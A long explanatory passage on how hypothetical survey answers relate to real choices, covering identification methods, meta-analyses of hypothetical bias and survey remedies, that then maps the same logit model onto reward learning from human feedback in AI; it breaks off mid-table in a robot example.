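Now the analyst sorts people by their answers. Among those who said 20 and 50 per cent, 20 per cent of the well and 30 per cent of the ill stopped, a difference of 10 points. Among those who said 70 and 100 per cent, 60 per cent of the well and 90 per cent of the ill stopped, a difference of 30 points. The two groups are the same size, so the average difference is 20 points, which is correct. She used the percentages only as labels, so she would have reached the same result if type 1 had answered 3 and 4 per cent and type 2 had answered 90 and 12.

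### What the method assumes

Méango and colleagues prove when this works for any choice between two actions. Here η stands for a person's unseen traits, x for her state of health, and P for her list of answers. The analyst wants to know μ(x), the share of the population that would stop working if everyone's health were x.

One assumption is that, among people with the same η, who falls ill is independent of what they would do if ill or if well. In the example, people of type 2 fall ill more often, but which of them fall ill is random.

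Another is that people with different traits give different answers, so the analyst could in principle work back from P to η. She doesn't have to do this, or know how people form their answers or how many traits there are. But the survey needs at least as many answers as there are traits, because if people differ in three separate ways, one question cannot tell them all apart.

The last assumption, overlap, is that among people who gave the same answers, some must end up ill and some well. If all 500 type 2 people fell ill, nobody could observe how they behave when well. The share of the population that would stop work if well could then be anything from 10 per cent, if no type 2 person would stop, to 60 per cent, if all of them would.

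If all three hold, then

μ(x) = Σₚ Pr(P = p) × Pr(stop work | health x, answers p)

with an integral in place of the sum if answers can take any value. For the example,

μ(ill) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60

μ(well) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40

The weights are each group's share of the whole population. If they were instead each group's share of the ill, one quarter and three quarters, the first line would give the misleading 75 per cent.

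Economists have used stand-ins for unseen traits since the 1980s, but they usually build them from a model of how people came to have the attribute in question. Here the attribute is ill health, and the survey replaces that model. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) argues that any survey exercise would work if the traits behind the real choice also drove the answers and the analyst could recover those traits. Scenarios that resemble the real decision are an obvious choice because they lead people to think about what will matter when they decide.

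The result is narrower than a utility function. The analyst learns how many more people stop work when they are ill than when they are healthy, but not how much they value an extra year of leisure.

### When answers and choices come from different people

Researchers often have survey answers from one sample and choices from another, sometimes deliberately, because answering questions about a decision may change it. Suppose an analyst has a survey that records people's answers and their later health, and a separate register of health and work. The survey shows that a quarter of the people who fell ill had given the lower answers and three quarters the higher ones. The register shows that 300 of 400 ill people stopped work, but the analyst can't tell which answers those 300 would have given.

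All 300 might have been people with high answers. Then 100 per cent of type 2 and none of type 1 stop when ill, and μ(ill) is 50 per cent. Or all 100 people with low answers stopped, along with 200 of the others. Then the rates are 100 and 67 per cent, and μ(ill) is 83 per cent. Both stories fit both data sets perfectly, so no amount of further data of this kind could decide between them. The same reasoning for people who stayed well gives the second line of this table:

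| What the analyst has | Would stop if ill | Would stop if well | Effect of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 30–90% | 20–60% | −30 to +70 points |
| Choices and a separate survey | 50–83% | 25–50% | 0 to +58 points |
| The same, if people with higher answers are at least as likely to stop | 50–75% | 33–50% | 0 to +42 points |
| Answers and choices from the same people | 60% | 40% | +20 points |

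The third line rules out the odd case where the people who stop are those who said they were unlikely to. Under that assumption, illness has an effect of at most 42 points, the difference in the raw comparison.

Méango and colleagues solve the general problem with optimal transport, which here means finding the pairings of two lists of people that make an average as large or as small as possible. They also show how to narrow the range with a variable that is related to people's traits but does not directly affect the decision. In a simulated retirement problem, choices alone put one of the shares between 29 and 79 per cent. Adding a separate survey, and analysing each sex on its own, narrowed this to between 41 and 74 per cent. Two further restrictions narrowed it to between 64 and 72 per cent. One of these restrictions was a strong assumption about how closely answers predict choices, so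 the last range is better evidence of what such assumptions can achieve than of what a typical survey would.

### Answers that hide the type, and traits that change

The method fails if different types of people give the same answers. Suppose type 2 people are embarrassed to admit how much they want to stop work, and answer 20 and 50 per cent like everyone else. Sorting by answers then puts all 1,000 people in one group, and the estimate goes back to 42 points with no sign that anything is wrong.

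A milder version of this is common, because people round their answers or surveys offer ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent. Méango and colleagues prove that this can remove nearly all the information the answers add, even when answers and choices come from the same people. Within that range, almost everyone who fell ill might have a true chance of stopping near 60 per cent, and almost everyone who stayed well a chance near 40. The analyst could then learn nothing from the behaviour of the ill about what the well would have done. Without further assumptions, she can learn no more than she could from choices alone, except in ranges where everyone in the same state of health made the same decision. She can learn somewhat more by assuming, for example, that the true chance of stopping rises steadily with the stated one.

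People's traits must also stay the same between the survey and the choice. Ordinary surprises are harmless if, among people with the same traits, they are unrelated to health. But suppose a woman answers as a type 1, then spends a year nursing her father, which damages her health and makes her want to stop work. Sorting by her old answers compares her with healthy people who no longer resemble her, so a decision partly due to her changed preferences is attributed to her illness. A shorter gap between survey and choice reduces this risk, though the questions may also have more effect on a respondent who is about to decide.

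### Health and work in later life

Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a representative sample of about 20,000 Americans every two years. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated their chance of working for pay in two years, both if their health were good and if it were poor. The 2018 interviews recorded their actual health and whether they had work. The analysis covers people aged 50 to 65 who had a job or wanted one in 2016.

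On average, respondents put their chance of working at 86 per cent if they were in good health and 61 per cent if they were in poor health. The answers also contained some information about type. People who later reported fair or poor health had given chances 5 to 7 percentage points lower than other respondents in every scenario. They were also about twice as likely to be out of work already in 2016.

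The table shows how many percentage points poor health adds to the chance of being out of work in 2018, with standard errors in brackets. The combined estimates come from the 879 people for whom both answers and outcomes are available. Since few people give the same pair of answers, the researchers used a machine-learning method to estimate how behaviour varies with those answers.

| Age | Stated answers | Actual outcomes | Outcomes, comparing people with similar answers |
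|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65 | 24.2 (0.9) | 15.8 (1.5) | 13.8 (4.2) |
| 50–59 | 24.0 (1.0) | 18.2 (1.7) | 16.3 (5.1) |
| 60–65 | 24.9 (1.7) | 10.8 (3.1) | 11.6 (9.2) |

People expected poor health to affect their work more than it did, especially close to retirement age. Adjusting for their answers barely changed the effect estimated from actual outcomes. Méango and colleagues conclude that in this case hypothetical bias was a bigger problem than unseen differences between people who fell ill and people who did not, if the answers capture those differences.

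That condition matters a lot, because the combined estimate would also be close to the one from outcomes if the answers were poor labels, just as it returned to 42 points in the example. The answers may be poor labels here, since at least half the respondents gave a 100 per cent chance of working in good health, so only their answers about poor health could be used to tell them apart. The combined estimates are also imprecise. For the whole sample, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 22 points, which includes the 15.8 from outcomes and narrowly excludes the stated 24.2. For people over 60, the interval includes all three estimates and zero. People who have lost their jobs may also describe their health as worse than they otherwise would, and sorting by earlier answers wouldn't correct this.

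The researchers then pretended that they could not link answers to outcomes. Using only gender as a common variable, they obtained a 95 per cent region of about 4 to 23 points. This is much tighter than the range in the invented example because people who later fell ill had given answers similar to everyone else's. If the answers had the same distribution in both groups, the range would shrink to a single value. A narrow range is useful only if the answers are good labels, since useless answers would also look alike in the two groups.

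### Other links between answers and actions

Other researchers have assumed more about how answers relate to actions. As Méango and colleagues describe it, the approach of Briggs and co-authors (2020) assumes that people differ in a single trait whose effect is simply added, that they learn certain things at a particular time, and that their expectations are correct, as in Manski's best case. The workers in the example would not meet the first assumption, because illness affects one type three times as much as the other. They would not meet the last either, because type 1 people expect a 50 per cent chance of stopping when the true chance is 30 per cent.

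Bernheim and co-authors (2021) allow answers to be wrong, but assume that a change in circumstances affects what people do only through what they say they would do. If that is right, everyone who says 50 per cent has the same actual chance of acting, whether they were asked about illness or good health. The analyst can then draw one curve from stated to actual chances and use it for everybody. In the example, the curve would match stated chances of 20, 50, 70 and 100 per cent to actual chances of 20, 30, 60 and 90 per cent respectively.

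A planner could estimate such a curve from what commuters say and do about buses and cars, then apply it to what they say about a train that nobody has ridden. Sorting people by their answers would not let her do this. But her predictions would be wrong if people exaggerate more about some things than others. For example, half of those who give the bus a 50 per cent chance might take it, but only a third of those who give the train the same chance. We can't tell from the retirement data whether one curve is enough. The average stated chance of being out of work was 14 per cent in good health and 38 per cent in poor health, against combined estimates of 18 and 31. People may have misjudged poor health in particular, or a single curve that pulls all answers towards the middle may account for both gaps.

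## How far do hypothetical answers depart from real choices?

To correct for exaggeration, a planner has to know how large it is. The simplest way to measure it is to offer the same good to two similar groups. For example, one group says what it would pay for a coffee mug without having to pay, while the other buys mugs with real money. If the first group's average is £6 and the second's is £4, the ratio is 1.5, so people overstated what they would pay by 50%. The economist Peter Bohm published a comparison of this kind in 1972. The question became urgent after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*).

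Researchers can also ask the same people both questions, but respondents may then try to look consistent. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found a smaller gap this way than when they compared separate groups. In choice experiments, where respondents pick from a series of menus, researchers usually tell one group that one of their choices, drawn at random, will be binding.

The "real" choices in these comparisons are often somewhat artificial. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a two-part review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), covers nearly 60 comparisons in economics and a dozen more in psychology. The second part reports that 39 comparisons used an experiment with some real consequences as their benchmark, and only seven used the behaviour of people who did not know they were being studied.

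### A large average and a modest median

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the typical gap. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. Three later meta-analyses found lower averages: *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020).

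| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio of stated to actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | almost 2 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 |

The typical comparison shows a much smaller gap than these averages suggest. The median ratio is 1.35 in the data of Murphy and colleagues and 1.41 in those of Atozou and colleagues. A few very large ratios raise the average. The largest in Murphy and colleagues' data is 25, and, for example, nine comparisons at 1.35 and one at 25 would average 3.7. The smallest is 0.76, meaning people paid more than they had said they would. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, reports an average overstatement of 21 per cent.

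The causes of a large gap are less clear. List and Gallet found less overstatement for private goods, such as a mug, than for public goods, such as a clean river. They also found less when researchers asked people what they would pay for something than when researchers asked what they would accept to give it up. Murphy and colleagues rechecked both results. The first held up, but the second depended on two extreme figures from a single study, which had used different methods to get the hypothetical and real values.

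In their own data, Murphy and colleagues found less overstatement when respondents chose between options than when they named a price. They found more among students, but every study of students took place in a laboratory, so the setting may explain the difference. The ratio also rose with the amount people said they would pay. In their simplest model, it is 1.84 at about $7 and 2.59 at about $27. (The article elsewhere gives a ratio of about 1 at $10, which doesn't fit these figures.) Some of this pattern may result from how the ratio is calculated. The stated amount is the numerator, so a study that happens to get unusually high answers will have both a high stated amount and a high ratio.

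Other meta-analyses disagree about several of these factors. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that methods that infer a price indirectly overstate it more than direct questions do. Foster and Burrows, whose results Atozou and colleagues tabulate, found more overstatement for private goods. Atozou and colleagues suspect that earlier models went wrong partly because they treated several results from one study as independent. Given these disagreements, there is no reliable published correction factor to apply to a new survey.

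### Enthusiasm, noise and trade-offs

A single ratio also can't show what has gone wrong in the survey. Respondents might be too willing to choose anything on offer, their answers might be more or less erratic than their real choices, or they might trade attributes off differently in the two settings. The commuter rail example can illustrate all three. On real trips, the weights were −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per pound, and reclining seats would have had a weight of +0.30 if they had been sold.

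| What happens in the survey | Per minute | Per pound | Reclining seats | Implied value of the seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.30 | £1.50 |
| People are too keen on the train in general | −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.30 | £1.50 |
| People answer more erratically than they travel | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.15 | £1.50 |
| People give cost two-thirds of its real weight | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.30 | £2.25 |

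General enthusiasm for the train changes only its constant. If it adds 1 to the train's utility, 54 per cent of respondents choose the train in the survey, while 30 per cent of commuters actually ride it. Joint estimation corrects for this by giving the survey its own constants and forecasting with those estimated from real choices. It accounts for the noise by estimating a scale ratio, which is one half in this example.

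Neither adjustment helps with the last row. The value of the seats is their weight divided by the weight on a pound, so if respondents give a pound only two-thirds of its proper weight, the value rises by a factor of 1/(2/3) = 1.5. They therefore overstate what they would pay by half, and no single multiplier turns their weights into the real ones.

A pooling test may detect the conflict, but the analyst must still decide which weight is wrong. If respondents neglected cost, the seats are worth £1.50. If they weighed cost against comfort correctly but exaggerated how much they dislike long journeys, the seats are worth £2.25. Both explanations fit the real trips and the survey equally well, because nobody has yet bought a reclining seat.

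General enthusiasm becomes a serious problem too if the train doesn't exist yet, because its constant then has to come from the survey, and the forecast includes all of that enthusiasm.

In their review, Haghani and colleagues report that many studies find bias in total willingness to pay and in how often people choose to buy at all, but not in the trade-offs between attributes once the analyst corrects for scale. In an experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, people overstated how likely they were to buy a beef steak but showed no significant bias in how much more they would pay for a better one. Alfnes and co-authors found the same with salmon. Participants in an experiment by Ready and co-authors were three times as likely to choose to donate when the donation was hypothetical. Haghani and colleagues also report differences in noise between hypothetical and real choices in every field they cover.

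This pattern makes hypothetical answers useful for estimating how people trade time against money, but less reliable for predicting how many tickets they will buy. Even for trade-offs, a small experiment can easily miss a difference between hypothetical and real choices, so a finding of "no significant bias" does not rule out errors large enough to matter in practice.

### Different fields, different directions

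The results of choice experiments vary a good deal by field. Seven of the ten studies in health economics found little or no hypothetical bias, while 11 of the 18 studies of consumer goods, mostly food and drink, found strong evidence of it. The 15 environmental studies gave mixed results, and only two of the 14 transport studies found no significant bias. Across all fields, studies that found bias outnumbered those that found it negligible by nearly two to one.

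Haghani and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors may take questions about treatment more seriously than shoppers take questions about pasta. The health studies also differ in that all ten compared the same person's answers and choices. People who remember their answers may try to act consistently with them, which could make hypothetical bias look smaller than it is. The two transport studies that found no bias were both of pedestrians choosing escape routes and did not involve money.

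In transport, by contrast, survey answers often understate the value people place on their time. Brownstone and co-authors found that drivers' actual choices in an American congestion pricing project implied a much higher value of time than survey answers did. Krčál and co-authors found the same in a laboratory, where people either imagined an unexpected wait or actually had to sit through one. The hypothetical value of the time was 70 per cent of the real one. In Australia, however, Li and co-authors found that survey answers overstated the value of time on public transport.

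Psychologists explain the low values by the hot-cold empathy gap, in which a calm person underestimates how she will feel, and what she will do, when she is hungry, angry or stuck in traffic. In a brain-scanning study by Kang and Camerer, people offered more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they might really have to eat it than when the choice was hypothetical. If this explanation is right, surveys will tend to overstate what people would pay for something pleasant and understate what they would pay to escape something unpleasant, so scaling all survey values down would be a mistake.

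Survey predictions can also become less accurate over time. Araña and León used a choice experiment to predict market shares for products that differed in how socially responsible their makers were. The forecasts were very accurate at first, but the market later changed in ways the survey could not reproduce, perhaps because buyers kept learning while survey respondents answered only once.

### Why answers drift from behaviour

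The empathy gap is one of several reasons hypothetical answers differ from real choices. Another is that respondents don't have to pay for what they pick, so they have little reason to think hard or keep to a budget. They may pick whatever looks appealing and ignore the price, which would produce the underweighting of cost in the table. The tendency for bias to grow with the amount at stake fits this explanation, subject to the earlier reservation about arithmetic.

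People also like to look generous, to researchers and to themselves. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter tested this by comparing hypothetical and real choices about donations to a wildlife campaign and about an ordinary voucher, and found significant bias only for the donations. Taylor and co-authors likewise found significant bias for planting trees in public places but none for a private good. Real donations may themselves be an imperfect benchmark, because a person who gives £10 in front of a researcher may be giving partly to feel good about herself.

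People who intend to act well may not do so when the choice is real. FeldmanHall and co-authors asked people whether they would keep money if it meant that someone else received an electric shock. People kept more when the money and shocks were real than when they were hypothetical. The gap shrank when the researchers described the situation in more detail, so it may have been partly because the first description left too much to the imagination. People also have to rely on imagination when a survey asks about unfamiliar goods. Someone who has never ridden in a driverless car has to guess whether she would be bored or terrified.

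Finally, some respondents mislead on purpose. A driver who opposes a planned toll road can pick the free route in every question, even if she would pay to use the toll road once it opened. A shopper who thinks a company will use her answers to set a price can pretend to be more careful with money than she is.

### When truth is the best reply

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that a survey can give people a reason to answer truthfully even though it takes no money from them. Respondents must care about the outcome and believe that their answers could affect it. The form of the question then determines whether a truthful answer serves their interests. If respondents think their answers will change nothing, all answers are equally good for them, and economic theory cannot predict which they will give.

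Suppose a council asks residents whether it should build a rail line and charge every household a levy of £30. The more people say yes, the more likely the council is to build it. A resident who values the line at £40 gains £10 if it goes ahead, so she should say yes. Her neighbour values it at £20 and would lose £10, so he should say no. Neither can do better by lying, because the answer affects only the chance that the line is built, not the size of the levy.

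Small changes to the question remove this property:

- If the council plans to ask for voluntary donations, the neighbour can say yes to get the appeal started and then let others pay.
- If the question is "What is the most you would pay?", a resident who expects the levy to be £30 regardless can help her cause by saying £100. If she expects the levy to follow the answers, she may say £10.
- If there are three possible routes and her favourite looks unpopular, she may pick her second choice to keep out the worst.

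The last case is a problem for choice experiments, which present several options at a time and ask many questions in a row. Meginnis and co-authors found deliberate misrepresentation in a choice experiment where they had assigned the values themselves and so knew what truthful answers would look like. This is evidence against some economists' view that the complexity of choice experiments discourages lying because respondents would struggle to work out which lie would help. However, Vossler and co-authors combined game theory with field experiments and concluded that choice experiments can draw out true preferences for public goods if participants believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

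For private goods, economists often use a procedure named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A buyer states the most she would pay for a mug, and a machine draws a price at random. If the draw is lower than her stated price, she buys the mug at the price drawn. Suppose the mug is worth £6 to her. If she says £8, she may have to pay £7 for it, and if she says £4, she may miss the chance to buy it for £5. Her best answer is therefore £6, but only because she really has to pay when the draw is lower than the price she stated.

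If the sale is imaginary, an elaborate auction gives a respondent no more reason to be truthful than a plain question would. This may be why Penn and Hu found that auctions did little to reduce bias compared with conventional methods such as a referendum vote.

### Trials of remedies

Survey designers have tried many ways to make hypothetical answers more realistic. The best-known is a script called cheap talk, in which they tell respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, give some reasons, and ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Designers also use certainty follow-ups, which ask respondents how sure they are of an answer so that analysts can discount doubtful answers. In a consequentiality script, they stress that the answers matter, for example because officials will see the results.

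In the meta-analysis by Penn and Hu, as Crane reports it, cheap talk reduced the gap between stated and real values by 41 per cent, certainty follow-ups by 99 per cent and consequentiality by 95 per cent. For someone who says £20 but would pay £10, these reductions would lower the stated figure to about £15.90, £10.10 and £10.50 respectively. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio of stated to real values is 1.08 in comparisons that used a remedy and 1.58 in the rest. These figures come largely from comparing different studies, and researchers who use remedies may also write better surveys.

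Individual trials give more mixed results. A cheap talk script reduced the bias in a food experiment by Chowdhury and co-authors but did not eliminate it. In a study of apples by Moser and co-authors, the reductions were not statistically significant for most attributes. Silva and co-authors found that the script worked only for people who considered the task easy. List and co-authors found that it worked but might also make people's choices less consistent with one another. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that the script reduces bias more when the good is public, when the designer adds a reminder about budgets, and when there is more bias to remove.

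The effect of a script may also fade as a respondent answers a long series of questions. Some designers therefore remind respondents at every question that they are free to choose nothing. Alemu and Olsen tested this repeated reminder in an experiment on novel foods that included a group making real purchases. It reduced or eliminated the bias for various attributes. Varela and co-authors gave the reminder only once, after a cheap talk script, and found that it had no further effect.

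In an early test of certainty questions, Champ and co-authors found that hypothetical donations exceeded real ones, but that the difference disappeared when they counted only the people who were very certain of their yes. To use this method, the analyst must choose a certainty cutoff and decide how to treat people below it. Beck and co-authors compared several ways of doing this and concluded that the wrong one can increase the bias. Bobinac found that people's reported certainty can depend on irrelevant information.

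Some researchers ask respondents to swear an oath to answer honestly. In a hypothetical auction run by Jacquemet and co-authors, people under oath bid more sincerely than people with money at stake. But in three of four choice experiments that used an oath, it did not change the estimated values. Haghani and colleagues point out that these experiments did not compare the answers with real purchases, so perhaps there was no bias for the oath to remove.

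In health surveys, giving people a night to think has lowered the values they state by up to about 40 per cent. Tilley and co-authors studied cash payments for better hygiene in Africa and asked people how much they would need to receive. Those given time to think named lower amounts than those who answered at once, and the lower amounts were further from what people later accepted.

About half of the 56 trials in the review have no real choices to compare the answers with. Researchers in those trials assume that people overstate, so they count any fall in the values as an improvement, even though the values may fall too far. A script that warns against exaggeration could make answers worse in the surveys where drivers understate the value of their time. The trials of consequentiality are more persuasive when they include real payments. Barrage and Lee found that answers given under a consequentiality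 script were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, while cheap talk removed the bias for only one of the goods they tested.

### Surveys that matched behaviour

Some surveys have predicted behaviour well without any such remedy. Jens Hainmueller and co-authors (2015) studied Swiss municipalities that had decided citizenship applications by popular vote. They asked survey respondents to judge imaginary applicants described by the same kinds of detail that voters had seen, such as age, occupation and country of origin, and compared each detail's influence in the survey with its influence in the votes. Méango and colleagues cite this study as part of their evidence that careful surveys can predict actual choices. The comparison concerns the weights people give to attributes, where choice experiments tend to do best, and respondents did not have to say what they would pay.

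Méango and colleagues also cite two studies of jobs as evidence that stated and actual choices give similar estimates of preferences. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017) let applicants for real jobs choose between offers with different wages and working arrangements. Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar (2018) asked university students to choose between hypothetical jobs. Both studies estimate how much pay people would give up for features such as flexible hours. Comparing their estimates is only a loose check, since applicants and students differ in age, experience and the jobs open to them. The estimates could agree because two differences cancelled out, or disagree even if everyone answered honestly.

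Mark and Swait combined physicians' survey answers about drugs for alcoholism with their actual prescriptions, and concluded that the preference weights estimated from the two sources were equal up to scale.

### Can a survey put a price on an oil spill?

The longest-running debate about hypothetical bias concerns contingent valuation, which uses surveys to describe a good, often one with no market, and ask people what they would pay for it. After an oil spill, for example, officials and courts may want to put a monetary value on the harm to people who will never visit the coast but are sorry to see it damaged.

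In 2012, the economist Jerry Hausman called contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something, hopeless. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, and that they would pay far less to get something than they would demand to give it up, a gap larger than standard theory can easily explain. He also argued that the amounts people state often don't rise as they should when more is offered. If people would pay about as much to save one lake as to save ten, their answers may reflect a general concern for lakes rather than the value of a particular number of them.

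Carson replied in the same year that critics rely too heavily on bad surveys. He argued that a survey can produce useful values if it describes a specific policy, explains how people would pay for it and convinces them that their answers count. He also argued that answers to well-designed surveys generally do vary with the amount on offer, and pointed out that leaving such losses out of a decision effectively values them at zero.

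The median ratio of stated to real values in the meta-analyses, about 1.4, is hard to reconcile with the claim that hypothetical answers are worthless. But the ratios vary so widely that the usual correction is crude. It divides stated values by two, as a panel convened by the American government suggested after the Exxon Valdez spill. If people had overstated by a factor of 1.4, this would give 70 per cent of the true value, and if they had overstated by a factor of five, it would give two and a half times the true value.

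Contingent valuation also measures a total value, the quantity that choice experiments most often get wrong. Most of the evidence on bias comes from goods that researchers could sell or causes that people could donate to. No one has ever had to pay to prevent an oil spill in the way these surveys describe, so the size of the error in that case is a matter of judgement.

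## How does reward learning from human feedback use the same model?

An economist who has put a price on an oil spill can report the number and stop. Developers of AI systems fit a utility function so that a machine can act on it, for example by choosing a route or writing an answer in a situation that nobody has recorded. Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. Both use the random utility model, under different names:

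| Econometrics | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Utility function | Reward function, or reward model |
| Choices with real consequences | Demonstrations, in which a person shows how to do a task |
| Answers to hypothetical questions | Comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs |
| Menu | Option set |
| Scale parameter, μ | Rationality coefficient, often written β |
| Maximising the log-likelihood | Minimising the training loss |

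Demonstrations resemble real choices only loosely, because the demonstrator may not bear the consequences. A driver who takes a bad route arrives late, but someone who steers a robot across a room to teach it may lose nothing by steering badly. Some engineers do use real choices. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved a measure of the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

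A machine trained only to copy what people do may fail when circumstances change, as may economic forecasts that don't model preferences. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which Fu and co-authors trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to imitate expert behaviour failed completely, while one whose designers had tried to separate the reward from the workings of its body learned to crawl.

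### The loss for comparisons

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. Under the two-option logit, the chance that the rater picks the answer she did pick is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make such choices as probable as possible, by minimising

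loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), r is the score and the sum runs over n comparisons. The South African comparison contributes 0.31 to the sum. If the two scores were the other way round it would contribute 1.31. These are the amounts, with the sign reversed, that a bus trip and a car trip added to the log-likelihood in the travel model. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as fitting a logit to survey answers by maximum likelihood.

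In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the question and answer. Developers fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. The commuter's choice had two such differences, in minutes and pounds. The small version of GPT-2 computes 768 features and the largest GPT-3 computes 12,288. These features have no names, so dividing one weight by another doesn't give a meaningful quantity like the value of an hour. Developers usually retrain the rest of the network at the same time, which changes the features too.

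### Where the demonstrations go

Language model developers usually have both kinds of data, but they don't fit one reward function to both. In the standard sequence that Liu and colleagues describe, the developer first trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons alone. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the model trained in the first step.

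The penalty brings the logit back. As Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes, with the usual measure of distance the best attainable model has the form

P(answer) ∝ P_imitation(answer) × exp(r(answer)/τ)

where τ is larger when the developer keeps the model closer to imitation. This is the calculation in the example of the reclining seats. If the imitating model gives one answer 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, and the first scores 0.30 higher, then with τ = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 1.35 and the first answer's share becomes 37 per cent.

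Demonstrations therefore set the starting shares, as real trips did through the alternative-specific constants, and the comparisons determine how to change them. But the planner used real trips to estimate the scale for the survey's weights, whereas the developer chooses τ. With τ = 0.1, the same scores would raise the first answer's share to 90 per cent, and the comparisons provide no way to tell which figure is right.

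### Why both fields arrived at the logit

Demonstrations can also inform the reward function directly, through inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust explain why this method leads to the formula that economists use for dynamic choices, although the two fields started from different problems.

Economists used the logit to explain why people in the same recorded situation act differently, and attributed the differences to reasons the analyst cannot see.

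Engineers had the opposite problem. A machine that always takes the action it currently thinks best will never find out whether another is better. To keep it exploring, they added a bonus for unpredictability, called entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

A machine chooses each action with exactly the logit probability if it maximises its expected reward plus σH. Here H is the entropy of its choice probabilities, and σ is now a number, the inverse of the scale μ.

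The two accounts agree because the entropy bonus equals the average value of the unseen reasons. Suppose these reasons have a scale of 1 and average zero across everybody. If an option is chosen with probability P, the people who choose it then have unseen reasons worth −ln P on average. For the commuters, that is 0.31 for those who take the bus and 1.31 for those who drive. Drivers need stronger unseen reasons because the car is worse on time and cost. The average over all commuters is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58, which is also the entropy of a 73 to 27 split.

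A third approach, by Ziebart and co-authors, starts from demonstrations. Suppose drivers spend certain average amounts of time on motorways and back streets. Many patterns of driving would produce those averages, and the method picks the most random one because it assumes the least beyond the data. The result is again a logit model, with reward weights set so that the model's averages match the drivers'. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing.

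What a machine should do depends on whether the randomness in people's choices comes from unseen reasons or from mistakes. Suppose a machine decides for the commuters and puts everyone on the bus, for a measured utility of −2.5 each. If those who drove had good reasons, the commuters averaged −2.19 when they chose for themselves, so the machine has made them worse off. If those who drove did so by mistake, the commuters averaged −2.77, so the machine has made them better off. Rawat and Rust point out that an early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treated the randomness as error, while economists treat it as unseen reasons.

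### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People also give machines information by correcting them, praising them or switching them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all of these into one model. The analyst has to specify what else the person could have done, and what each of those options means for the machine's behaviour. Then

P(c) = exp(μ r(c)) / Σ exp(μ r(c′))

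where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What her options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The two routes |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrated any possible route | Those routes |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
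| Praises or scolds the robot | The reverse | The route it took, or the one she expected |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | A random route that fits each instruction |

Much of the information in a choice comes from the options the person had. Someone who tells a robot "Do not go into the water" probably doesn't want it to stand still, even though that would obey the instruction, because she could have told it to stand still. A model can capture this if it includes the instructions she didn't give. The state in which people leave a room is also evidence of their preferences. If a carpet lies on the shortest path and has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it.

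The analyst knows the options in a comparison because she wrote them, but she has to guess which options a person giving a demonstration was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to a wrong reward. For example, if the robot's arm couldn't reach over the table, a demonstration that goes round the table doesn't show whether the person minds the arm going over it.

To combine several pieces of feedback, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

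P(all feedback) = P₁(c₁) × P₂(c₂) × … × Pₙ(cₙ)

Each factor has its own option set and its own μ, but all share one reward function. With one demonstration and one comparison, the logarithm of this product is the joint log-likelihood for real trips and survey answers, including the separate scale for each source. The product also keeps the assumption that, once we know the reward, one piece of feedback doesn't help us predict the next. This fails if a person has a lasting taste that the reward function leaves out, as with commuters who love trains.

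### A robot and a rug

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and can go over a rug, around it, or out through the hall. The robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Its owner wants it to stay off the rug under "tidy" and to hurry under "quick".

| Route | Reward if she is tidy | Reward if she is quick |
|---|---|---|
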